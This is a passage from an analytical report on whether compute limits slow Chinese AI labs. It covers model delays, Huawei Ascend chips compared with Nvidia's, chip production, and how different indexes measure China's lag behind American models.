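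The other possible cause of the delay is the redesign. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in V3.2 and reworked it for V4. Both changes are visible in the published models, so DeepSeek certainly spent time on them. But V4.1-Flash, which also had a new design, followed less than five months after the V4 preview, which suggests that a redesign doesn't have to take so long. V4.1-Flash also needed fewer chips, since its pretraining used less than half as much compute as V4-Pro's.

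This comparison is slight evidence that a lack of compute delayed V4, but one team may have been working on V4.1's design long before V4 was finished. The two explanations also overlap, because a lab with few chips has more reason to redesign its model before it attempts a large run. If DeepSeek finished V4's design months before it started pretraining, it was probably waiting for chips, whereas if pretraining began as soon as the design was ready, research was the bottleneck. DeepSeek hasn't published either date.

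The way DeepSeek serves its customers also suggests that it is short of compute. The company says in its Chinese announcement of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that it charges half price at off-peak times to allocate resources more sensibly and encourage users to shift their tasks. Sending V4-Pro's requests to V4.1-Flash also saves compute, since the smaller model uses far fewer parameters per token. A company with spare chips might do both to cut costs, but these measures make most sense for a company that struggles to meet peak demand.

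### The delays of late 2026

Z.ai's delay is the clearest so far. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, and in October Huxiu expected it within one or two months. On November 26, a Reuters report in The Business Times cited two people who said the model wasn't out. One of them said that Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but that new US limits on renting chips abroad could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

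The model was due in November and its training was still unfinished, so it was probably behind schedule before the rule took effect. The rule can therefore explain a slip into 2027 better than the missed November date. The same person partly blamed the earlier delay on American labs' safeguards against distillation. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

Moonshot AI's reported delay is only a forecast. The company usually releases a major model about every six months, as it did with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. The next major model, presumably Kimi K4, would then come out around July 2027 or later instead of January 2027.

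One can check whether that forecast is reasonable. Market research cited by Huxiu suggests that Moonshot does about 70% of its frontier pretraining on Nvidia chips rented abroad. Without them it would have 30% of its capacity, and the same run would take 3.3 times as long:

- Usual pretraining, by DePue's assumption: two to three months.
- The same run with 30% of the capacity: about seven to ten months.
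- Whole release cycle: 11 to 13 months instead of six.

This is close to Moonshot's own figure, but both rest on unnamed sources, and the calculation assumes that Moonshot neither finds other chips nor trains a smaller model. The condition may also not be met, because Moonshot could do part of K4's training before the grace period for existing data centres ends in February 2027, and some operators may get licences.

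Tencent's warning is better evidence because it comes from a named executive speaking to investors. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next model would take longer to train. Tencent had released a preview or full version of its Hunyuan model about every two months since rebuilding its training infrastructure in February, most recently Hy4 on November 4, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the call. Investors had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year.

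Lau also said that Tencent's training and inference were getting much more efficient every year and that it had trained Hy4 very efficiently, according to a TMTPost bulletin. He still expected a delay because the company faced limits on both the compute it rents and the compute it builds. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency can quickly make up for lost chips. Chips seemed to limit Tencent less in serving customers. 卫夕指北 quotes James Mitchell, Tencent's strategy chief, as saying that a surprisingly limited number of Chinese chips could now run the company's models very effectively. Lau has some reason to blame Washington, since doing so gives him an excuse if Hy5 is late for other reasons, but executives of listed companies take a risk if they mislead investors.

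| Lab | What had happened by late November 2026 | What was still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Release in early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot AI | No reported delay to a major release | K4 around mid-2027 or later, if it loses all overseas compute |
| Tencent | Hy4 came out on November 4 | A longer wait for the next version |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Pro had no announced date | V5 trained on Ascend chips in 2027 |

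Most of the other Chinese models expected that autumn arrived on time. In October Huxiu reported that MiniMax had just released M3.1 and that four more models were due within one or two months: GLM-5.5, Kimi K3.1, Qwen 4.0 and Hy4 Pro. By late November versions of all but GLM-5.5 had appeared. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in the same week as the new US rule. These releases are evidence against a general slowdown before November, but they don't show that the rule is harmless, because the labs must have trained the models before it took effect. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

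### Delays at American labs

American labs have also missed release dates, despite having far more compute. In April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed GPT-5 by a few months. He said that combining its parts was harder than OpenAI had expected and that the company wanted enough capacity to meet demand. GPT-5 came out that August, three months after DeepSeek had reportedly planned to release R2. OpenAI also postponed its open-weight model twice that summer, the second time to run more safety tests.

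Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is an even closer parallel to R2. Meta announced the model, which has about two trillion parameters, in April 2025 while it was still in training. It then postponed the release, and as far as outsiders know, the model never came out. Meta owned many times more chips than DeepSeek, so a flagship model can fail even at a lab with plenty of compute.

Sixteen months between flagships isn't unusual either. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5, its next much larger model, in February 2025, almost two years later. Like DeepSeek, OpenAI released several improved models in between.

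A late model is weak evidence of a compute cap unless something connects the delay to chips. R2's delay was connected to one kind of chip, which DeepSeek could stop using. For V4, the connection is plausible but indirect. Tencent's warning and Moonshot's forecast explicitly connect delays to chips, and both concern a rule that affected many Chinese labs at once and no American ones. If the labs that rent most of their chips abroad all slow down in the first half of 2027, while those with more chips at home keep to their schedules, coincidence and ordinary research problems will be much less plausible explanations.

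## Training large models on Chinese chips

US export controls can cap Chinese labs' compute only while those labs need foreign chips. Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, already run finished models for large numbers of users. Training a new frontier model on them is harder, and DeepSeek reportedly failed when it tried with R2 in 2025. US limits on renting compute overseas have since given Chinese labs a stronger reason to try again.

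### Why training is harder than inference

A model can answer a question using one small group of chips. If one of them fails, the operator sends the question to another group. In training, thousands of chips work on one model. Each group processes part of a batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the prediction error. The chips then add up these corrections, update the parameters and start the next step together.

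DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, so the run took at least 350,000 steps. At every step, one slow chip or connection can hold up all the others. One failed chip can stop the run, and the engineers have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

Training also needs far more memory. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 0.8 terabytes when stored mostly as 4-bit numbers for inference. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also stores the corrections and running averages of past corrections:

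1.6 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 26 terabytes

That is about 32 times as much, and it leaves out the intermediate results of each step.

Small numerical errors matter more too, because each step builds on the last. While training V4, DeepSeek had repeated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers. Going back to an earlier copy of the model helped only for a while, so DeepSeek capped those values and temporarily changed how it routed tokens whenever a spike occurred.

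DeepSeek also made its calculations exactly repeatable. Chips round their results, so the sum of many numbers can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. With repeatable calculations, engineers can replay a failed step and look for the cause. The search is harder on an unfamiliar chip because the fault may lie in the model, the software or the hardware.

### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

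Huawei makes two versions of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, with the same processor design but different memory. The cheaper 950PR is for processing prompts and running recommendation systems, while the 950DT is for generating text and training models. The table gives the manufacturers' figures. One petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

| Chip | Processing power (petaflops) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Link bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
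|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 (16-bit) | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 (8-bit) | 128 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 (8-bit) | 144 | 4 | 2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 (8-bit) | 80 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 (8-bit) | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 (8-bit) | 288 | 8 | 1.8 |

The 950DT has a fifth of the B300's processing power and half its memory bandwidth, but slightly faster links to other chips. It even scores lower than the older 910C on total processing performance (speed × number length), the measure in the US export rules:

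- 910C: 800 × 16 = 12,800
- 950DT: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The 950DT is still the better training chip for a lab like DeepSeek. It can train directly in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek does, and its links are more than twice as fast.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) provides the best public measurements of training on Ascend chips. It describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on the 910C. With the public software the team started from, the chips reached only 11.7% of their theoretical speed on V4-Pro.

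One reason was limited memory. The 910C joins two processors, each with 64 gigabytes. V4-Pro used more than 50 gigabytes on each processor, even with a schedule the team chose to save memory. That left too little memory for a schedule like DeepSeek's, which keeps two pieces of the model on each processor. The original software had to split the model finely to make it fit, which increased traffic between chips. Communication accounted for 52% of the processors' recorded working time.

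DeepSeek's sparse attention also ran inefficiently on the 910C. It took about a quarter of the remaining calculation time, mostly because the chip's arithmetic units sat idle while it moved scattered data. Methods that save compute on Nvidia chips may therefore save less on Ascend until engineers write new software for them.

The team rearranged how the chips divided the model, combined many small operations and used an AI agent to rewrite some of the slowest code. This raised speed to 34.2% of the theoretical maximum, almost three times the starting level. DePue assumed 35% when he estimated how many Blackwell chips Chinese labs had used, so with enough engineering, Ascend chips may reach about the same share of their theoretical maximum as Nvidia's do, though Ascend's maximum is much lower.

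### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips and delivers about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips, delivers about 180. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws about 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia system about 145. By these figures, the Huawei system has about 1.7 times the processing power but uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

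The successor, the Atlas 950, links 950DT chips. Huxiu reports that Huawei has confirmed a version with 1,024 chips and plans one with 8,192. The larger version would have the processing power of about 1,600 B300s.

Chips exchange data more slowly when they work in larger groups. DeepSeek has published Ascend software for sending tokens to experts and collecting the results. In tests with the experts spread over eight chips, each chip could send 375 gigabytes a second. With 128 chips, that rate fell by about 15%, and the rate for collecting results fell by 20%, from 347 gigabytes a second to 278. The loss is moderate, but the tests used early firmware, and Huxiu warns that commercial systems may be slower.

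Failures also become more common as a cluster grows. Huawei advertises an average of 300 hours between failures for a cluster of 1,000 chips. If each chip is equally likely to fail, the average for a larger cluster is:

300 hours × 1,000 ÷ number of chips

At that rate, a 16,000-chip cluster has one failure every 19 hours, or about 77 in a two-month run. If each failure takes up an hour in lost work and restarting, the cluster loses about 5% of its time.

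However, Huawei's figure looks optimistic. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. Huawei may be counting only some kinds of failure. Nvidia's customers have had years to build tools that isolate a broken chip and resume training quickly, and Huxiu notes that Ascend still lags in this area.

### Software

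Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has far fewer users. The Chinese computer scientist Zheng Weimin considers this the main weakness of Chinese AI chips. In DoNews's *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026), he says people would use a chip with 60% of the performance if its software were good enough.

The gap has narrowed for inference. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software could run them properly on release day, according to Shan and colleagues. When V4 came out, Huawei's could too, while AMD's barely worked. Huawei's engineers prepared code for V4's particular design before the release, so they don't seem to have caught up by copying CUDA feature by feature.

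DeepSeek has since helped with the layer below by publishing Ascend versions of its tools for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips on September 30, 2026. Cailian Press's *国芯训练国模！* (2026) reports that they correspond one to one with tools DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the demanding models that Huawei needs to improve its hardware. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software and chips by 2028, or even 2027.

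The evidence for large-scale training is thinner. Huawei's developer community has published a guide to pretraining models with more than a trillion parameters, but it tested the method only on V4-Flash, which has 284 billion, and relied on calculations for larger models. Huxiu points out that the guide doesn't disclose how many chips the test used or what share of their theoretical speed they reached.

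### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Press accounts disagree about how much DeepSeek's V4 relies on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on the city of Hangzhou's website, presented the model as a symbolic break from Nvidia and noted that DeepSeek's technical report names Nvidia and Ascend chips side by side.

The passage in *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't support that reading. It describes a test, on both kinds of chip, of a method for calculating and exchanging data at the same time. DeepSeek reports how much the method speeds up inference, including the generation of attempts for reinforcement learning, but the passage doesn't cover pretraining.

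DeepSeek doesn't name the chips that trained V4 in the report's chapters on infrastructure and pretraining, but the details suggest they were Nvidia's. DeepSeek extended the training system it had built for V3, which ran on Nvidia chips. It checked its new code against CUDA versions and published the tested method only for CUDA. DePue also found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in both V4 models. DeepSeek could have generated some of the reinforcement learning attempts on Ascend, since that is a form of inference, but it almost certainly pretrained V4 on Nvidia hardware.

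Ascend's clear role was serving the finished model. Part of DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei chips from the first day, according to Shan and colleagues. Chow and Chen, of the South China Morning Post, report that Huawei announced support for V4 on both 950 chips within hours of the model's release.

Other developers have trained models on Chinese chips, but none of these projects amounts to pretraining a frontier language model.

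| Model | Chips | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu, 718 billion parameters | About 10,000 older Ascend chips | Trained a large language model |
| Z.ai's GLM-Image | Ascend | Trained an image generator from start to finish |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | Moore Threads S5000 | Trained a model for controlling robots |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted in Shenzhen | Ascend 910C | Post-trained an existing model |

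Pangu is the best evidence that Ascend chips can handle pretraining. The model is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3, and Huxiu says the chips reached about 41% of their theoretical speed. But Huawei designed both the chips and the model, so its engineers could adapt each to the other. Shan and Patel also don't count Huawei among the frontier labs, so Pangu doesn't show that a leading lab could move its own methods to Ascend without losing quality or time.

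Z.ai released GLM-Image in January 2026 and presented it as the first leading image model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a flagship language model. DePue found an older Nvidia pattern in the newest Z.ai language model he could examine, so the company doesn't seem to have moved its main work to Ascend chips.

The Shenzhen project drew the most attention. In June 2026 the city's government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910C chips. Feng (2026) explains in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that the team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is harder than the common shortcut of adjusting only a small share of them.

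The aim was to make V4 better at operations research, which includes problems such as scheduling deliveries. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The project was a real technical achievement, but it started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained. In its main stability test, the team trained the smaller V4-Flash on 128 processors for 800 steps without a numerical failure:

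800 steps × 128 texts × 8,192 tokens ≈ 840 million tokens

DeepSeek had pretrained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many as this run used. Such a short run on so few processors doesn't test whether a cluster of 10,000 chips can keep training for months.

iFlytek has long advertised its Spark language models as products of Chinese computing power, but its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, says domestic compute is going through a painful period that has limited training on very long texts, according to DoNews. His complaint fits the measurements from Shenzhen, since training on long texts requires a lot of memory. Moonshot AI reportedly uses Chinese chips mainly for post-training and does nearly all its pretraining on Nvidia chips.

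### DeepSeek's plan for the Ascend 950DT

DeepSeek may soon provide the first real test of training large models on Chinese chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said Liang Wenfeng had told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering the chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek calls the plan its biggest gamble.

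The chips would go partly to a data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The reported timetable is:

- **Late 2026:** first deliveries, and the earliest date for starting to pretrain the next frontier model
- **2027:** the main period for training that model, which reports call V5
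- **2028:** delivery of the full order, which may take 18 months or more

Reports differ on how DeepSeek will use the chips. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), which relays a September Bloomberg story, says they will mainly run finished models. Bloomberg said training would stay on Nvidia chips, while The Information's October report described DeepSeek pretraining on the 950DT. Both could be right if DeepSeek sets aside a small part of the order for training. Huxiu treats the late-2026 start as a general direction rather than a firm schedule, because Huawei was still testing the large 950DT systems in October.

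A small part of the order would be enough for a model of V4-Pro's size. V4-Pro's pretraining took roughly 9.7×10²⁴ operations. Suppose DeepSeek used 16,000 of the chips, a tenth of the order, and reached a fifth of their 8-bit speed, as it did with V3:

9.7×10²⁴ ÷ (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) ≈ 3 million seconds, or 35 days

If deliveries came at an even pace over 18 months, 16,000 chips would arrive in about two months, so the number of chips shouldn't prevent DeepSeek from repeating a run of that size. Success will depend more on failures, software and numerical stability, the areas where there is the least public evidence about Ascend.

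A larger model would strain the chip supply. If DeepSeek's reported eight-trillion-parameter model used five times as many parameters per token as V4-Pro and was trained on the same amount of text, training it on the same 16,000 chips would take almost six months.

Even the full order would leave DeepSeek far behind the largest American labs. By processing power, 160,000 of the 950DT chips equal about 32,000 B300s. That would nearly double the 35,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan estimate DeepSeek has now, but the average top American developer already has 1.37 million.

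### How many chips China can make

A successful training run would show that Ascend chips work. China would still have to make enough of them, and two parts limit production.

SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. It has to print some layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and creates more defects. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's Ascend processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier. If a silicon wafer holds 60 processors and 40% work, it supplies 24, enough for 12 chips with two processors each. If 80% worked, the same wafer would supply enough for 24 chips.

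That figure predates the 950. Shan and Patel don't give a yield for the new chip, but they report that only a fraction of its processors and memory stacks meet Huawei's target. Huawei sorts the parts by quality and sells many variants, pairing weaker processors with weaker memory. This lets it sell parts it would otherwise throw away, but it could make large training runs harder, because the chips in a run have to keep pace with one another. A lab needs thousands of the same variant or has to give the weaker chips less work.

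The second part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor. South Korean and American companies make most of the world's supply, and the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Huawei has developed its own HBM for the 950, but one of its rotating chairmen named memory as a bottleneck, along with chipmaking and the optical parts that link chips. Huxiu reports that Huawei will supply as many chips as it can make. Huxiu also cites industry estimates that rising HBM prices are making Chinese chips more expensive and leaving them with less memory.

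Estimates of total output are low compared with American production. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony to a Senate committee, cites the Institute for Progress:

| | Estimated production in 2026 (B300-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 62,000 to 160,000 |
| United States | about 6.89 million |

Huawei's output would be about 1% to 2% of the American total. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon. Feith and the institute both want tighter export controls.

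A separate estimate suggests that the range is reasonable. Research cited by Huxiu puts yearly production of the 950DT in the hundreds of thousands, with DeepSeek's 160,000 chips making up about 40%. That implies about 400,000 chips a year, equivalent to 80,000 B300s. The estimate covers only one chip model, which Huawei is just starting to produce in quantity.

Chinese labs may soon need to replace foreign chips. If the top five developers rent a third of their compute abroad, as Chinese companies overall probably do, they rent about 215,000 B300-equivalents. Huawei's entire 2026 output couldn't replace that, even at the top of the range and with no other customers.

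When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, it said that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting how many users the model could serve, and that it expected to cut the model's price sharply once Huawei's 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. Large orders like DeepSeek's could leave smaller labs with fewer chips. Huxiu expects some of these labs to turn to other Chinese chipmakers for inference.

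### Whether the cap is temporary

Those who think the cap is temporary expect Huawei to improve faster than export controls can hold it back. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each with about twice the processing power of its predecessor. Controls may also have strengthened Huawei by giving it customers who can't buy the best foreign chips. According to Shan and Patel, this is how Huawei gained DeepSeek as a partner.

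Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said China is only "nanoseconds" behind in chips, but DoNews suspects that such praise hides how large the gap is.

Electricity is a more solid Chinese advantage. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, so it can better afford Huawei's less efficient systems. But chips are much scarcer than power at the moment. If a B300 needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and Huawei's systems need 2.3 times as much for the same work, then Huawei's highest estimated output for 2026 would draw:

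160,000 × 2 kilowatts × 2.3 ≈ 740,000 kilowatts

That is less than 0.1% of China's average electricity generation. Cheap and plentiful power will become a decisive advantage only if China can make many more chips.

The usual reply to Huawei's roadmap is that Nvidia's chips are improving too. Shan and colleagues note that Nvidia introduces a new design every year and keeps improving its older ones. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, its 970 chip will reach about four petaflops in late 2028, less than the five that Nvidia's B300 offered in 2025. Feith cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

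Comparing single chips understates what Huawei can do by linking many together, so total output is the better measure. Starting from the Institute for Progress's estimates, if Huawei tripled its output every year while American output doubled, it would need about nine to 12 years to catch up. That would happen sooner if American companies cut their spending or if SMIC's yields rose quickly, and later if the US and its allies stopped China from buying more chipmaking machines. Feith says Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China many of these machines.

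A Chinese lab can train a frontier model if it has enough reliable chips in one place, even if China's total chip output doesn't match America's. DeepSeek could have enough in 2027 if Huawei's 950DT works as planned. A successful training run would make it much harder for the US to stop any single Chinese model by restricting Nvidia chips. It would help less with running experiments and agents and serving customers, which use most of a lab's compute and depend on how many chips Huawei can deliver each year.

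## How the lag is measured and why the measures disagree

The lag depends on the measure as well as the models. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on one popular index and about five months behind on another. Most published figures come from four sources: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Arena's ratings, Artificial Analysis's index, and the tests CAISI runs for the US government.

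### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for a few years at most, because at first almost every model fails it and later almost every model passes. The ECI therefore links 41 benchmarks of different difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams.

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a single capability score, its ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

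expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The steeper the benchmark's slope, the faster the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together from benchmark results, without using release dates or training compute. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

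In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, Kimi K3 scores 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. The table applies the formula to both. The first two benchmarks are real, and the third is invented.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score, Kimi K3 | Expected score, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 72% | 80% |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 92% | 97% |
| A harder test | 160 | 0.21 | 36% | 63% |

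The same difference in capability produces a gap of five percentage points on ARC-AGI and 27 on the harder test. Two models can therefore look almost equal on a benchmark that both have nearly mastered. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly meant that a model could complete tasks twice as long, measured by how long they take a person. If that still holds, Fable 5 can handle tasks about twice as long as K3.

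The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say this isn't strictly true. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often differs from the human test data the standard methods were designed for.

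Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. By September 2026, recalculation had shrunk the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 9.4 points to 6.6. At 14 points a year, that cuts the lag from eight months to less than six. The lag is still seven and a half to eight months when measured from the date an American model first reached V3.2's level, so this method is less sensitive to recalculation.

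### Arena's ratings and the 2.7% gap

Arena is a website that measures which answers people prefer. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then calculates ratings from the votes, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that voters prefer model A to model B:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

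Stanford University's 2026 AI Index uses these ratings to compare the two countries. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 was rated 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) presented this as a sign that the gap had largely closed.

The 39-point gap means that Opus 4.6 should win about 56% of votes between the two models. The percentage gap has no useful meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the models would have 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4%, but voters would prefer Opus 4.6 just as often.

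Even that narrow advantage doesn't imply a short lag. GPT-5 had the same advantage over GPT-5 mini, although the smaller model scored about four points lower on the ECI, a level American models had first reached around four months earlier. A lag of several months can produce only a narrow preference because many questions are too easy to separate two good models, and voters can't always tell which of two expert-sounding answers is correct.

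To convert 39 points into months, one needs to know how fast the best ratings rise. According to Caixin's summary of the Stanford report, DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, which puts o1 at about 1,406. The top American rating therefore rose by about 97 points in 13 months:

97 ÷ 13 ≈ 7.5 points a month, and 39 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 5 months

This is a rough estimate from two dates, and Arena's ratings can shift as new models and votes come in. But it suggests that a 2.7% gap is compatible with a lag of about five months. On the same figures, the gap grew from 0.4% to 2.7% in those 13 months, so they are poor evidence that it had closed.

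*China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the state-run newspaper China Daily in October 2026, put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Stanford's report had the gap in Arena ratings at 0.4% in early 2025, so 3% can't be a record low on that measure. Converting 3% into months of lag would require knowing which scale was used and how fast models improve on it.

### Artificial Analysis's index

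The company Artificial Analysis scores models from 0 to 100 by taking a weighted average of about ten tests, with weights it chooses. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls this score the most popular benchmark for comparing open and closed models. Unlike the ECI, the score is not adjusted for difficulty, so a rise from 90% to 95% on an easy test counts as much as a rise from 10% to 15% on a hard test with the same weight.

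Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the index when K3 came out, according to scaling01, who considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. It can therefore help a company choose a model for office work. But a lab that concentrates on programming agents will look closer to the frontier on this index than on one that gives more weight to hard mathematics.

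### CAISI's tests

CAISI also uses item response theory, but in a simpler version with no slopes, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the difficulty of individual tasks, while the ECI works with whole benchmarks. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

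On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models and tests them itself on rented servers. Two of the nine benchmarks it used for V4 Pro were not public. It limits the number of tokens a model may use on agent tasks, so a model that needs many tokens to reach an answer may run out. CAISI's scores therefore reflect efficiency as well as ability.

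### How far behind Kimi K3 was

Scaling01 measured K3's backward-looking lag by finding the American models that scored just below and just above K3 on each index. An American lab must have reached K3's level between those two releases.

| | Artificial Analysis | Preliminary ECI | Epoch AI's later ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3's ECI score | – | 155.5 | 157.3 |
| American model just below | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 5 |
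| American model just above | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5 |
| Range for the lag | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Estimate within that range | 1.5 months | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |

The two models in the Artificial Analysis column are inferred from their release dates, which match scaling01's range exactly. scaling01 calculated the preliminary score from the few results available just after the announcement. Epoch AI has since published its own score of 157.3, with an uncertainty interval from 154.7 to 159.7.

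That is almost two points higher, but it hardly changes the lag, because Fable 5's score also rose, from 160 to 162.5, and K3 still falls between the same two American models. The uncertainty in K3's score matters more. If the other scores are right, its interval allows a lag of about four to seven months.

K3 is roughly level with Opus 4.8 on both indexes, but the indexes differ on when an American lab first reached that level. On the ECI, OpenAI reached it by March with GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses extra compute for each answer. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so every earlier OpenAI model it had rated was below K3.

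Some of the difference comes from those Pro versions. Without them, the first American model above K3 on the ECI is the ordinary GPT-5.5, from April 23, and the one just below K3 is GPT-5.4, from March 5. The lag would then be 2.8 to 4.4 months. That is still about twice the figure from Artificial Analysis, and the different mix of tests probably explains much of the remaining difference. K3 did well in programming and agent work but poorly on FrontierMath, which counts towards the ECI.

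Scaling01 also fitted trend lines to each country's best models, which makes the result less dependent on a single release. The lines give a lag of 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis and 6.1 months on the ECI. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis but never on the ECI. Supporters of the efficiency case and the compute case can therefore each cite a trend that fits their view.

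Scaling01's forward-looking estimates put the lag behind Claude Mythos Preview at 8.6 months on Moonshot's own trend and 11 months on the general Chinese trend, but these are less certain. Even if the target score of 161 is right (its likely range is 158 to 166), uncertainty in the trends widens the estimates to 7.1–10.6 months and 8.7–14.4 months.

The target is doubtful because it was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the two versions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Scaling01 estimated that Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year, and at that rate a target two points higher would add almost two months to the company's lag.

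### The dispute over CAISI's method

CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was about eight months behind drew criticism from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. Florian Brand, who wrote most of that passage, argued that three tests accounted for the large gap in scores:

- **CTF-Archive-Diamond**, a cybersecurity test. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.
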